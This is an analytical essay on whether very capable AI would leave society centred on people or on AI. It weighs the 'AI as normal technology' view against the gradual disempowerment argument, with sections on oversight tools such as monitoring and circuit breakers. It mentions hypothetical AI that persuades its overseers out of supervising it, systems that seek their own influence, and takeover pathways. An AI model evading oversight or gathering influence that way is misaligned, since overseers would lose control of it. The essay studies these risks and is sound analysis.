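# Would very capable AI leave human society centred on people or on AI, and what decides which?

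## What it means for a society to be centred on people or on AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some of the work that employers used to need educated people for, and the companies that build it hope to make systems that can do nearly all of it. If they succeed, society could be broadly human-centred or AI-centred. In a human-centred society, people do much of the valued work, hold the recognised expertise and make the consequential decisions, in fact as well as in name. In an AI-centred society, AI systems do most of the work and make most of the consequential decisions. Neither term implies approval, and neither definition depends on how comfortably people live. People who run their own affairs in a human-centred society may be poor and overworked, and an AI-centred society may keep its people in luxury without giving them a say over anything.

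The question is about as old as the computer industry. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He had kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think: hunting for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. A machine could take over most of that work. Later champions of human-machine teamwork count him as a founder, but he expected the teamwork to end. He wrote that partnership was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede thinking in the distant future to machines alone. Before then he foresaw an interim of perhaps fifteen years, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He also qualified his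 claim that people would set the goals, saying they would do so "at least in the early years".

Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) collected conflicting essays from technology experts on how much control people would have over important decisions by 2035. Raymond Perrault, a computer scientist at SRI International, could not see life-and-death medical decisions ever becoming fully automatic. Marcus Foth hoped, given the state of the planet, that the humans now in control would no longer be in control. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future thought the most common situation would be one in which people wrongly believe they are in control. They all wrote before the current generation of systems existed, and their essays are not a representative sample, so the canvass is mainly useful as a record of the possibilities that informed people took seriously.

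### Who works, who decides, who owns, who benefits

Four questions are easily confused here. The first is who does the work, meaning whether people or machines produce the things that others will pay for. Economists track this roughly through the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people as pay. The second is who decides what a firm, a court or a ministry does. The third is who holds legal title to whatever produces income, which in an AI economy would include the models, the data centres and the companies that run them. The fourth is who ends up with the benefits, such as goods, health and free time.

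Working, deciding, owning and benefiting are already separate in ordinary life. A pensioner with shares owns and benefits without working, and a salaried surgeon works and decides but owns none of the hospital. AI may have begun to separate these roles too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, that AI itself accounted for most of the recent acceleration, and that human researchers still controlled the process. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, but this estimate comes from informal polls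 and interviews and deserves little weight. A larger caveat is that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Still, if the account is roughly right, AI now does much of the work at one company while people still make the decisions.

The four measures can move separately, but they still affect one another. A person's pay buys her shares and her vote protects her benefits, so losing one may lead to losing another. The definitions of the two societies mention only work, expertise and decisions, so many arrangements fall between them, such as one in which machines do nearly all the work and people still make the decisions.

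Authority to decide can be formal or effective. Formal authority is the legal or official right to decide. Effective authority is actual influence on the outcome, including the power to frame the question, refuse the answer and reverse it afterwards. A constitutional monarch who signs every bill has plenty of formal authority but hardly any effective authority, while for a trusted adviser it may be the other way round. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), calls for a coexistence of humans and AI "in which humans retain meaningful agency". Meaningful agency presumably requires effective authority, since a right to sign things would hardly be enough.

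### Three hard cases

Suppose a company's board approves every proposal its AI system makes, and no director could tell a good proposal from a bad one. The board formally decides everything but has almost no effective authority, because the directors did not frame the proposals, have no grounds for refusing one, and would not know when to reverse course. Licklider described something similar in the military control systems of his day, which he called "humanly extended machines". Their operators kept mainly the functions that engineers had failed to automate. The board still signs the approvals because company law has not let anyone automate that step.

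Directors have always approved things they could not judge, such as an engineer's stress calculations or a tax opinion, but they could hire a second engineer, and a whole profession could follow the first one's reasoning. A board with an expert who can check the proposals would regain some authority. Cascio similarly thinks that when people choose from options a system supplies, the effect on their agency can be minor as long as they are able to do something else. But an override is of little use to people who can never tell when to use it, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, is a reason to expect the override to go unused. By the measure of who decides, the company is AI-centred, whatever its articles of association require.

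Citizens who live well on dividends but decide nothing score high on benefit, and also on ownership if the dividends come from shares they hold. If AI systems do the work and make the decisions, their society is AI-centred by definition, and some people would choose it. In another of Cascio's scenarios, the public knows it is not in control and is content, because it has come to trust the machines' decisions more than its own. The case is hard because a person or an AI system decides whether to pay the dividend, and citizens without effective authority can do nothing if it shrinks. The four measures, taken on a single day, would not show whether the citizens' comfort was permanent or could end at the next policy review.

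It also matters which people decide. If forty people with powerful AI systems make the consequential decisions, nobody would say that the society is centred on people, even though people are deciding. This is power concentration, in which a small group gains control while most others lose it. Cascio gave it a separate scenario, and it fits neither of the two definitions well.

The hardest case for these definitions is an owner whose AI agent follows her wishes better than she could herself. It manages her shares, casts her votes at shareholder meetings and turns down offers she would have regretted accepting. She makes none of the individual decisions, yet events match her wishes more closely than they did when she ran her own affairs. One test of whether she has lost or gained authority is what happens when she changes her mind in a way the agent did not predict. If she can find out what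 it has been doing, and her new instruction prevails, she has effective authority and exercises it through the agent. If the agent would keep serving the wishes it had inferred, she has the satisfaction of getting what she wanted but not effective authority.

The test works less well when the agent also shapes its owner's wishes. Gary Grossman worried, in the Pew canvass, about algorithms that feed people's preferences back to them until they become people they never consciously meant to be. An owner like that might never use the test, because she would never change her mind. David Weinberger, another of the essayists, distrusted the idea that autonomy means forming a desire and then carrying it out. If he is right, the owner never had a wish free of outside influence for the agent to follow. The notion of effective authority settles the clear cases but not the ones in between. A society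 of such owners would have a further difficulty, since a million agents can each serve one person faithfully and still together produce an economy that nobody chose.

### Two neighbouring questions

"Human-centred AI" is the name of a design principle, which is narrower than the idea of a society centred on people. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) describes an approach that puts human well-being first, aligns systems with human values and preserves the user's agency. A hospital could buy only software designed this way and still halve the number of people who use it, because the principle covers how a product treats its users, not how many users there will be or what they will have the power to decide.

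Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, goes further and argues that AI cannot be anything other than human-centred. She defines AI as any relationship in which people hand some part of their cognitive labour to an artefact, so that an abacus can qualify, and she sorts these relationships by what they do to people's skills. Enhancement builds skill, replacement leaves it alone, and displacement erodes it while concealing the human labour still involved. A child who uses a calculator before learning to add is mostly a case of displacement; so, for Guest, was the digital computer that took over from NASA's human computers. (Displacement also has a plainer sense, which suits a comparison of societies better: AI does the work in a person's place, as against augmentation, where it makes her own work more productive.)

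If Guest is right, every AI system counts as human-centred, so the phrase "human-centred AI" cannot distinguish one society from another. Her argument does bear on the measure of who works. If hidden, underpaid workers are correcting a system's output, a tally that credits the output to the machine is wrong. But how much of this labour current systems rely on is an empirical question, which a conceptual argument like hers cannot settle. Even if they rely on a lot of it, that would not show that the workers decide anything.

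A sudden AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against the will of the people who built them, is also a separate matter. It would presumably produce an AI-centred society, but firms, parliaments and consumers could produce one without any seizure of power, through many purchases and contracts over time that each looked sensible when made. This process is known as gradual disempowerment. Evidence about hiring, law and what customers want is therefore more useful here than evidence about whether an AI system would attack its developers.

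### How capable AI is in late 2026

Very capable AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”*, an extract from a book about the AI industry, describes a practical version as a machine that could join a team indefinitely and do a job from end to end. It compares today's models to a consultant whom a firm can hire only once, who reads up on the project, does a finite amount of work and is then replaced by a new one. The gap between the two can be larger than it looks, since a process that is 99.9 per cent automatic may still need somebody on duty.

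Capability is distinct from both alignment and diffusion. Aligned AI does what its developer or user intends, though the two may intend different things. Paul Saffo complained in the Pew canvass that AI systems will always work for someone, "and that someone will be their boss and not you". All three hard cases can arise with AI that is perfectly aligned with somebody. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through organisations and daily life, and a system can exist for years before it changes how most town halls work.

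No system had clearly reached the level of very capable AI by November 2026, though on some kinds of work the gap was closing fast. The usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. In May METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that half is a low bar and that the tasks were all software development. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a press account of METR's latest update, reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Results on messier work partly support Marcus. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,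 and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the research institute Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the institute's own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the horizons on real research are far shorter than the benchmark suggests, and that the gap is widening.

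People can accept all of these findings and still disagree about what will happen. Some expect people to stay in charge because AI will spread slowly through organisations and remain a tool. Others expect competition to displace people step by step, because anyone who keeps a person in a role that AI could fill will have higher costs and lose ground to rivals who use AI instead. A third view is that people will lose their work, but some or all of them will keep control as owners and voters.

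## The view that people stay in charge because AI remains a tool

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting people to stay in charge. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so a normal technology can still bring enormous change. They reject the idea that AI is something like a new species that acts on its own. They describe today's AI as a normal technology, predict that it will remain one, and recommend treating it as one. They expect AI to become far more advanced, but still think that people and organisations will hold most of the control. They decline to guess what comes after that, arguing that nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have planned for computers.

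The word "normal" has irritated people with different worries about AI. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, treated the word as a rhetorical move. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), which warns about superintelligent AI, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wishing it were true, though the essay could be popular for that reason and still be right.

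### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and separate both from diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the World Bank's site, Narayanan gives the large language model as an example of invention, a code editor built on one as an example of innovation, and people making simple apps for themselves as a sign of early adoption.

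Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They suspect that AI researchers crowd around fashionable ideas and neglect others, as they once neglected neural networks for decades, but the argument does not depend on this.

Innovation is slower because developers have to learn from real-world use, where mistakes can do harm. A chess program can improve by playing against itself for a few hours, but a hospital tool has to be tried on real patients. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One reason was that the model took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that the doctor had already spotted the problem. Much of what a developer needs to know is also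 tacit knowledge that nobody in the organisation has written down, and what one hospital learns may not transfer to the next.

Diffusion is slower still, because people have to change their habits and organisations have to change their structure. Electricity is the standard example. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electrification hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Law adds further delay where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

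The pace of improvement in AI models is therefore not evidence for or against their view. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers persuaded by the disappointment might not have understood the thesis. The argument's immunity to benchmark results would be a weakness if nothing else could count against it, but the speed of adoption could, and so could two predictions they made about what AI would be unable to do.

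### Capable but unreliable

Part of the delay comes from a gap between capability and reliability. If an AI agent always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of its tasks, a firm can hand those over and keep people on the rest. If it instead has a 30 per cent chance of failing at each task, somebody has to check everything. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) complained that none of the agent benchmarks his team had examined could distinguish between these two cases.

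His team grouped ten to twelve measures of reliability under four headings: whether an agent gives consistent results, whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether it knows when it has failed, and whether its failures are recoverable. They applied the measures to models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply in that time, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and working without a person.

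This is good evidence that capability scores overstate how ready AI is to work alone. It does not show how long the gap will last, because a rise of ten points could be most of the improvement a particular job still needs or very little of it. Narayanan also lists reliability among the barriers that AI companies will not remove in the laboratory. But reliability seems different from regulation and tacit knowledge, which are also on the list, because a laboratory can presumably train a model to be more consistent. If one did, people would have less need to check routine work, and the case for their staying in charge would need a more lasting basis.

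### Intelligence, power and two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor think the view that people will stay in charge can rest on the difference between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think improvements in AI make people more powerful.

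People who fear superintelligence usually worry that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that people will then lose control of them. Many doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on making sure that powerful systems have acceptable aims. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may rise indefinitely, but they would rather limit what organisations allow capable systems to do, so that those systems do not gain power.

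Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think the right comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help. But a person with an AI system can always match the system by copying its answer, so matching it doesn't show that the person contributed anything. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, a human player paired with a program can already hardly do better than defer to it.

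Much therefore depends on how many real tasks are like chess, and they think few are. Chess rewards fast calculation, which most work does not require. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and leave people in control of the whole system. In many other areas, they argue, chance limits what anyone can achieve, and people are already close to that limit. In 2026 Narayanan gave the example of the weather, which no intelligence could forecast precisely a year ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic.

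They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The trained humans may work in teams and use simple automated tools. The self-interest condition matters because many persuasion tests measure only whether someone's opinion has changed, or put little at stake. In one test they discuss, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which would go to charity, and people give to charity anyway.

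Both predictions leave some room for dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how large a lead would be meaningful, and they admit they are unsure how much to allow for familiar human weaknesses, such as forecasters' poor calibration and persuaders' limited patience. Researchers have since tested AI on both forecasting and persuasion, and some of the argument over the results depends on this wording.

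Forecasting and persuasion were good choices because both bear directly on who decides. If AI forecast far better than any trained team, a manager who overruled it would usually get worse results and would learn to stop. If it could talk people into acting against their interests, it could talk its overseers out of supervising it.

### Control without approving everything

The most familiar form of control is the human in the loop, where a person must approve each AI decision or action. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will work, because constant approval wastes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving without checking or a less careful competitor wins. They are equally doubtful about training the AI system well and leaving safety decisions to it. They place most of their hopes in methods between these extremes, many of which engineers already use for other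 machinery and software.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order its supplies. Under least privilege, the agent can buy from approved suppliers up to a set amount but cannot open patient records or touch the payroll. Monitoring software alerts a manager when an order looks unlike earlier ones. A circuit breaker halts the agent's purchases if the day's spending passes a threshold, and a fail-safe then falls back on last month's standing order. The hospital can cancel any order within a day. Every quarter an auditor compares a sample of orders with what the wards used. Nobody approves each purchase, but the staff still have a good deal of effective authority because they decide what the agent may do, can stop it and can undo much of what it has done.

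Narayanan and Kapoor expect work of this kind to fill a growing share of people's jobs. Before industrialisation most jobs were manual labour, and a factory worker today spends much of the day monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. They think office work will shift towards supervision in the same way. They also expect people to spend more time specifying tasks, which is harder than it sounds, for example when paying an outside firm to write software. As machines make some tasks cheap, they expect people to move to tasks that machines cannot yet do, including some that do not exist today.

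By 2026 they had a more detailed account of this for software. In an interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan divided an engineer's work into three roughly equal parts: deciding what to build, writing and fixing the code, and delivering the result, including testing it, maintaining it and being accountable for it. AI has shrunk the second part, he said, while the other two have grown. The arithmetic partly supports him. If AI cut the time for the second part to nothing and changed nothing else, an engineer would finish projects one and a half times as fast, which is far from replacing her. The Anthropic staff who estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive claimed far more than this allows. Either their informal estimate is much too high or AI has begun to shrink the deciding and delivering there as well.

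Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, supported by regulation, to be the main thing keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They admit that firms will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but believe that the resulting accidents will discourage them. This reasoning is persuasive when failures are visible and hurt the firm responsible, as when an airline loses passengers after a crash. They offer social media as a counterexample, because harms are so hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm that neither customers nor regulators imposed much discipline on the companies. An AI system that slowly made a firm's decisions worse, or its managers less able to judge them, might be closer to the social media case.

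### How fast AI is spreading

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the adoption rate, adjusted for how intensively people use AI, would be a key number to watch. Their figures came from August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI. Most used it infrequently, so it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are too old to support conclusions about late 2026.

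In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would be using AI by early 2031, although new technologies rarely spread at a steady rate. These figures don't measure how much of a firm's work has changed, because a shop whose owner drafts the occasional email with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its call centres around AI.

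Large companies are moving faster. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey reported that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise. The figures are self-reported, and "scaling" can mean many things. Still, the history of electricity would lead one to expect more use of agents with no wider effect on profit. The same pattern would appear if the agents did not work very well, or if profits took another year to respond.

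ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one for every seven people alive. By this measure AI has spread extraordinarily fast, but the count includes anyone who uses the product once in a week, whether to plan a dinner or to draft a contract. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between having software available and changing how one works, and they never claimed that access would spread slowly. The user count measures something much closer to availability. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a meeting of historians that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

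The figures fit the claim that deep changes in organisations lag well behind access to AI. They do not establish that the changes will take decades, because a technology's early years can look much the same whether it is about to spread quickly or slowly. AI can also spread quickly in some places. If METR's account of Anthropic is roughly right, AI already does much of the research at a company that both develops and uses it. None of these surveys measures who makes decisions, and a firm that uses AI for very few of its working hours might still use it when management sets strategy.

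### The executive who always takes the advice

A chief executive who follows an AI system's advice on every acquisition, closure and senior appointment is in much the same position as the board that approved proposals it could not judge. She has most of the hospital's controls, since she can cancel the contract, limit the system's access and order an audit. But those controls work for the hospital because a bad order leads to a strange invoice or an empty shelf. It may still be unclear after ten years whether a company should have bought its rival, so a monitor would have nothing to flag.

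Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the chief executive does not need to defer to the system. If much of business depends on chance, as they think elections do, the system's judgement will not be much better than her own AI-informed judgement. Overruling it would then do her little harm and give little advantage to a rival who always deferred. This reply is good if their prediction about forecasting is right and also applies to business decisions. Otherwise, she is in the same position as the chess player.

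In the Persuasion interview, Yascha Mounk put it to Narayanan that existing companies want a person they can blame and dismiss when something goes wrong, but that new companies built around AI from the start might replace much more of that human judgement. Narayanan agreed that this was a key disagreement with critics who share his timescale but expect a larger change. In his keynote he discussed the extreme case, in which AI systems own and run companies and hire and fire people. He called that future dystopian whether or not the AI is aligned, because of what it would do to human dignity and democratic government, and said that preventing it would take policy, politics and hard work. These are reasons to resist that future, so they support "normal technology" as a recommendation. They don't support it as a prediction, because they give a rival firm no reason to avoid handing control to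 AI.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can learn to do everything a person can do, including managing other AI systems. The pseudonymous blogger sees no reason why it could not. A company can pay enough people to record themselves doing a job, then train the next model on the recordings. If that works for supervision too, the jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into will go the same way as the jobs they left.

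Narayanan answers that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check. A computer can check whether code runs, but no automatic test can establish that a research question was worth asking. He therefore expects people to move from building things to evaluating them, much as sailors moved from rowing to navigation. Two results give him some support. His team gave AI agents a few thousand dollars each and research problems that human researchers had already solved but not yet made public. The essay reporting the first two cases, listed under August 2026 in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, is titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Both results describe current systems, though, and theahura's claim is about what further training will do. Recordings would probably teach a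 model least where experts disagree about what good work looks like. That is a reason to expect AI to take over supervision later than many other jobs, but a weaker reason to expect that it never will.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have changed

Their 2026 essays mostly extend the argument to particular professions, and they are turning the original into a book for publication in 2027. They come closest to conceding something when they discuss the argument's scope. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI would affect employment slowly but thought its dangers were abnormal. The two replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their case about misuse had always been separate. Slow diffusion delays the effect on jobs because companies have to reorganise,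 but by their own account it gives no protection against people who use AI to do harm, because attackers don't have to reorganise anything. They want governments to strengthen society's defences, in hospitals and power grids for example, rather than restrict which models companies may release.

They have also adjusted how they treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors. In 2025 they thought a gradual increase in automated AI research was more likely than a sudden breakthrough. In July 2026 Narayanan called his framework correct "unless and until" a discontinuity of this kind occurs, and said he took the companies pursuing it seriously. He denied that it would put everyone out of work because, for example, a new drug would still need clinical trials that often last ten to fifteen years. He also said today's models are good enough to transform the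 economy over a couple of decades, as firms and regulators remove the obstacles.

The emphasis on markets has also changed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that market forces would do most to keep people in control. A year later Narayanan said that this outcome was not guaranteed and described staying in control as a fight, including in his own work. He spends about ten hours a week learning new methods and subjects. He tries not to use AI agents as black boxes, and he tries to master a task before letting AI help with it because he fears losing his skills. Narayanan has a strong reason to make this effort because he studies AI agents for a living. Most firms would give their employees ten hours a week to do the same only if they believed it was profitable.

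## The view that competition displaces people step by step

A firm that gives its staff ten hours a week to keep up their skills has higher costs than a rival that lets AI do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that pressures like this could push people out of the economy, culture and government until they have little influence over any of them. A version appeared that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

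Gradual disempowerment of this kind can happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do. It can happen even if the systems do exactly what their users ask, as long as users keep having reasons to ask for more.

### Six claims

Kulveit and his co-authors use the word "aligned" for institutions as well as for AI systems. An economy or a state is aligned, in this sense, to the extent that it gives people what they want, and it may still be unjust. Their argument then runs as follows:

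1. Economies, states and cultures shape people's future, and at present they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the institutions also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If institutions come to need less human labour and thought, people will lose some of both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what people want.
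4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Institutions affect one another, so when people lose influence over one, they may lose influence over the others.
6. If enough institutions drift far enough, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of what humanity could have become.

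Kulveit and colleagues attach no probability to institutions drifting that far.

The 2025 paper acknowledges that parts of its argument are older. Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like" (2019) described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure. Christiano also expected training to produce systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns. Andrew Critch has written about multipolar failure, in which many competing AI systems bring about a disaster that none of them planned. He and Stuart Russell described a "production web" of companies that automate themselves to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those are faster too. Once such companies can supply one another, they no longer need people as workers or customers. In 2024 Critch gave a personal estimate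 of 50 per cent that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. The 2025 paper mainly adds an explanation of why institutions serve people now, and therefore of what people could lose.

### People on both sides of the counter

The explanation is implicit alignment, the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they depend on people to function. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a customer in a rich country who can count on finding coffee for sale. Farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas supply it, mostly for the money, and none of them has to care whether she gets it. She can pay them because somebody pays her for her own work.

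In the United States, labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. These shares overlap because one measures income and the other measures spending. If AI did the work, labour's share would fall, and consumer spending would probably fall too unless people had some other income. AI may also influence the spending people still do, by recommending products to shoppers and choosing suppliers for firms.

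People also steer the economy on purpose. They boycott companies, go on strike and refuse to work in industries they disapprove of. Like implicit alignment, these methods depend on somebody needing people's work or money. A tobacco company that struggles to hire good chemists could instead use AI systems, which would do the work unless somebody had trained them to refuse. A strike costs an employer little if AI can keep the plant running.

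### Four pressures to use AI

Kulveit and colleagues identify four pressures, including competition, that would make firms replace people even if nobody wanted the overall result. They expect AI to eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, so a company that insists on close human oversight would lose ground to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted almost the opposite, that the careless company would suffer for its errors. Both predictions could come true at different times, because oversight helps a company while the checker catches enough mistakes to justify the delay, but not once mistakes become rare enough.

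AI is also easy to copy. A hospital that wants a hundred more radiologists has to wait years while they train. If one AI system reads scans well enough, the hospital can run a hundred copies as soon as it can pay for the computers, and they will work through the night. Investors looking for a business that can grow quickly therefore have a reason to prefer one that relies on AI, even if people would do the work equally well.

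The law requires employers of human workers to pay a minimum wage and social security contributions and to meet safety standards. By contrast, the 2025 paper describes AI as working in a "regulatory vacuum". That was an exaggeration even then, since China had binding rules on generative AI and the European Union had passed its AI Act. But neither set of rules raises the price of an AI system's work the way a payroll tax raises the price of a person's.

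The remaining pressure begins before AI can do the job. A student who expects AI to translate contracts in ten years has less reason to spend five years learning to do it, and a firm with the same expectation has less reason to train her. Both put their money into AI instead. When the time comes, there are fewer good translators to compare AI with, which makes the expectation more likely to come true. A shortage of translators would normally raise their pay and draw students back, but it may not do so here, because students would have to believe that the higher pay would last for most of a career.

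Governments and individuals face their own pressures. A government may fear that its army will fall behind a rival's, and a lonely person may find an AI companion more patient than anyone she knows.

All of these pressures can begin before AI is able to work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. The study is mostly about cases where an assistant distorts what its user believes or values. If teams with this problem still outperformed people working without AI, a growing share of important work would reflect values that people would not otherwise hold, even though a person had taken part in all of it. That would count against the view that people will stay in charge as long as AI remains a tool.

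### Richer but with less say

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people's own spending accounts for 70 of them, roughly as in the United States. AI then makes the economy ten times as large, while people's share of the spending falls to 14 per cent. They now spend 140 units, twice as much as before, but their spending determines only about a seventh of what the economy produces, down from most of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The usual statistics would look excellent, because people would be getting richer and GDP would be growing fast.

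In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. If AI companies in the same example bid up the prices of land, energy and food fourfold, people's 140 units would buy only half as much of those things as their 70 units once did. Suppliers might also stop making goods that only people need as people's share of the market shrank. Entertainment could remain plentiful, as could drugs that keep people in a pleasant state of mind. The paper's third possibility is that markets become so fast and complicated that no person can take a meaningful part in economic decisions, leaving people like well-fed cattle on an industrial farm.

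Relative disempowerment is not obviously bad. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that the aristocracy lost much of its influence in the Industrial Revolution, and that people do not generally think this was bad. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that even a comfortable version would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to the ends it chose. The comparison with the aristocracy is also limited, because the aristocrats' influence passed to other people, whom their grandchildren could join by taking a job or starting a business. People whom AI had displaced from nearly all work could not regain influence that way.

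### From the economy to politics and culture, and back

An example helps in judging the claim that when people lose influence in one institution, they lose it in others. Suppose the insurers in one country replace their claims handlers with AI. Wages and the taxes on them fall, and profits rise. The government taxes the profits and pays the former handlers a benefit, which solves their income problem. Kulveit and colleagues would say that the state has still gained leverage over the handlers and they have lost leverage over it, because they used to help fund it and now depend on it.

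The insurers then ask the government to drop a rule that a person must approve any large refusal. The minister now depends more on their taxes and not at all on the handlers', so has more to lose by refusing. Meanwhile the insurers advertise how quickly AI settles a claim. The company that sells them the AI may also own a social network, since most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies with heavy investments in advanced AI. Young people stop training as claims handlers, and after a few years most voters have never met a handler and don't know what problems handlers used to catch. The government drops the rule with little protest. Banks and law firms ask for the same treatment, with more money behind the request and fewer people in a position to object, and the next round of replacement is faster.

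Each step in this process is familiar. The tobacco industry spent decades using its wealth to influence both governments and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, and many people came to look down on it. The paper accepts that influence between institutions can help people as well as hurt them. It predicts that the influence will hurt them because the pressures to use AI affect firms, governments and individuals at the same time, leaving no institution free of those pressures to correct the others. It also notes that stigma can cripple an industry by making it hard to recruit talented people, and an industry that used AI in their place would be less vulnerable to this.

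### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The argument depends mostly on the premise that institutions serve people because they depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues write that people can easily overlook this implicit alignment because they have never seen its absence. The premise is also hard to test, because nobody has seen how an economy or a state behaves without that alignment. The nearest thing to a test is a state that lives on oil revenue and needs its citizens less, but it is only a partial test because such a state still employs people as soldiers, police and officials.

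Slavery is a problem for the premise, because plantation owners depended entirely on the work of enslaved people and did not serve them at all. Dependence seems to protect people only when they can withhold what others need, for example by quitting, striking or leaving the country. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, strongly endorses the argument but concedes that many dictators have needed people to work and fight for them and have still served them badly. He doubts that taxation does much to explain political representation. He gives more weight to people's ability to rebel or not turn up for work, and expects AI to take away both.

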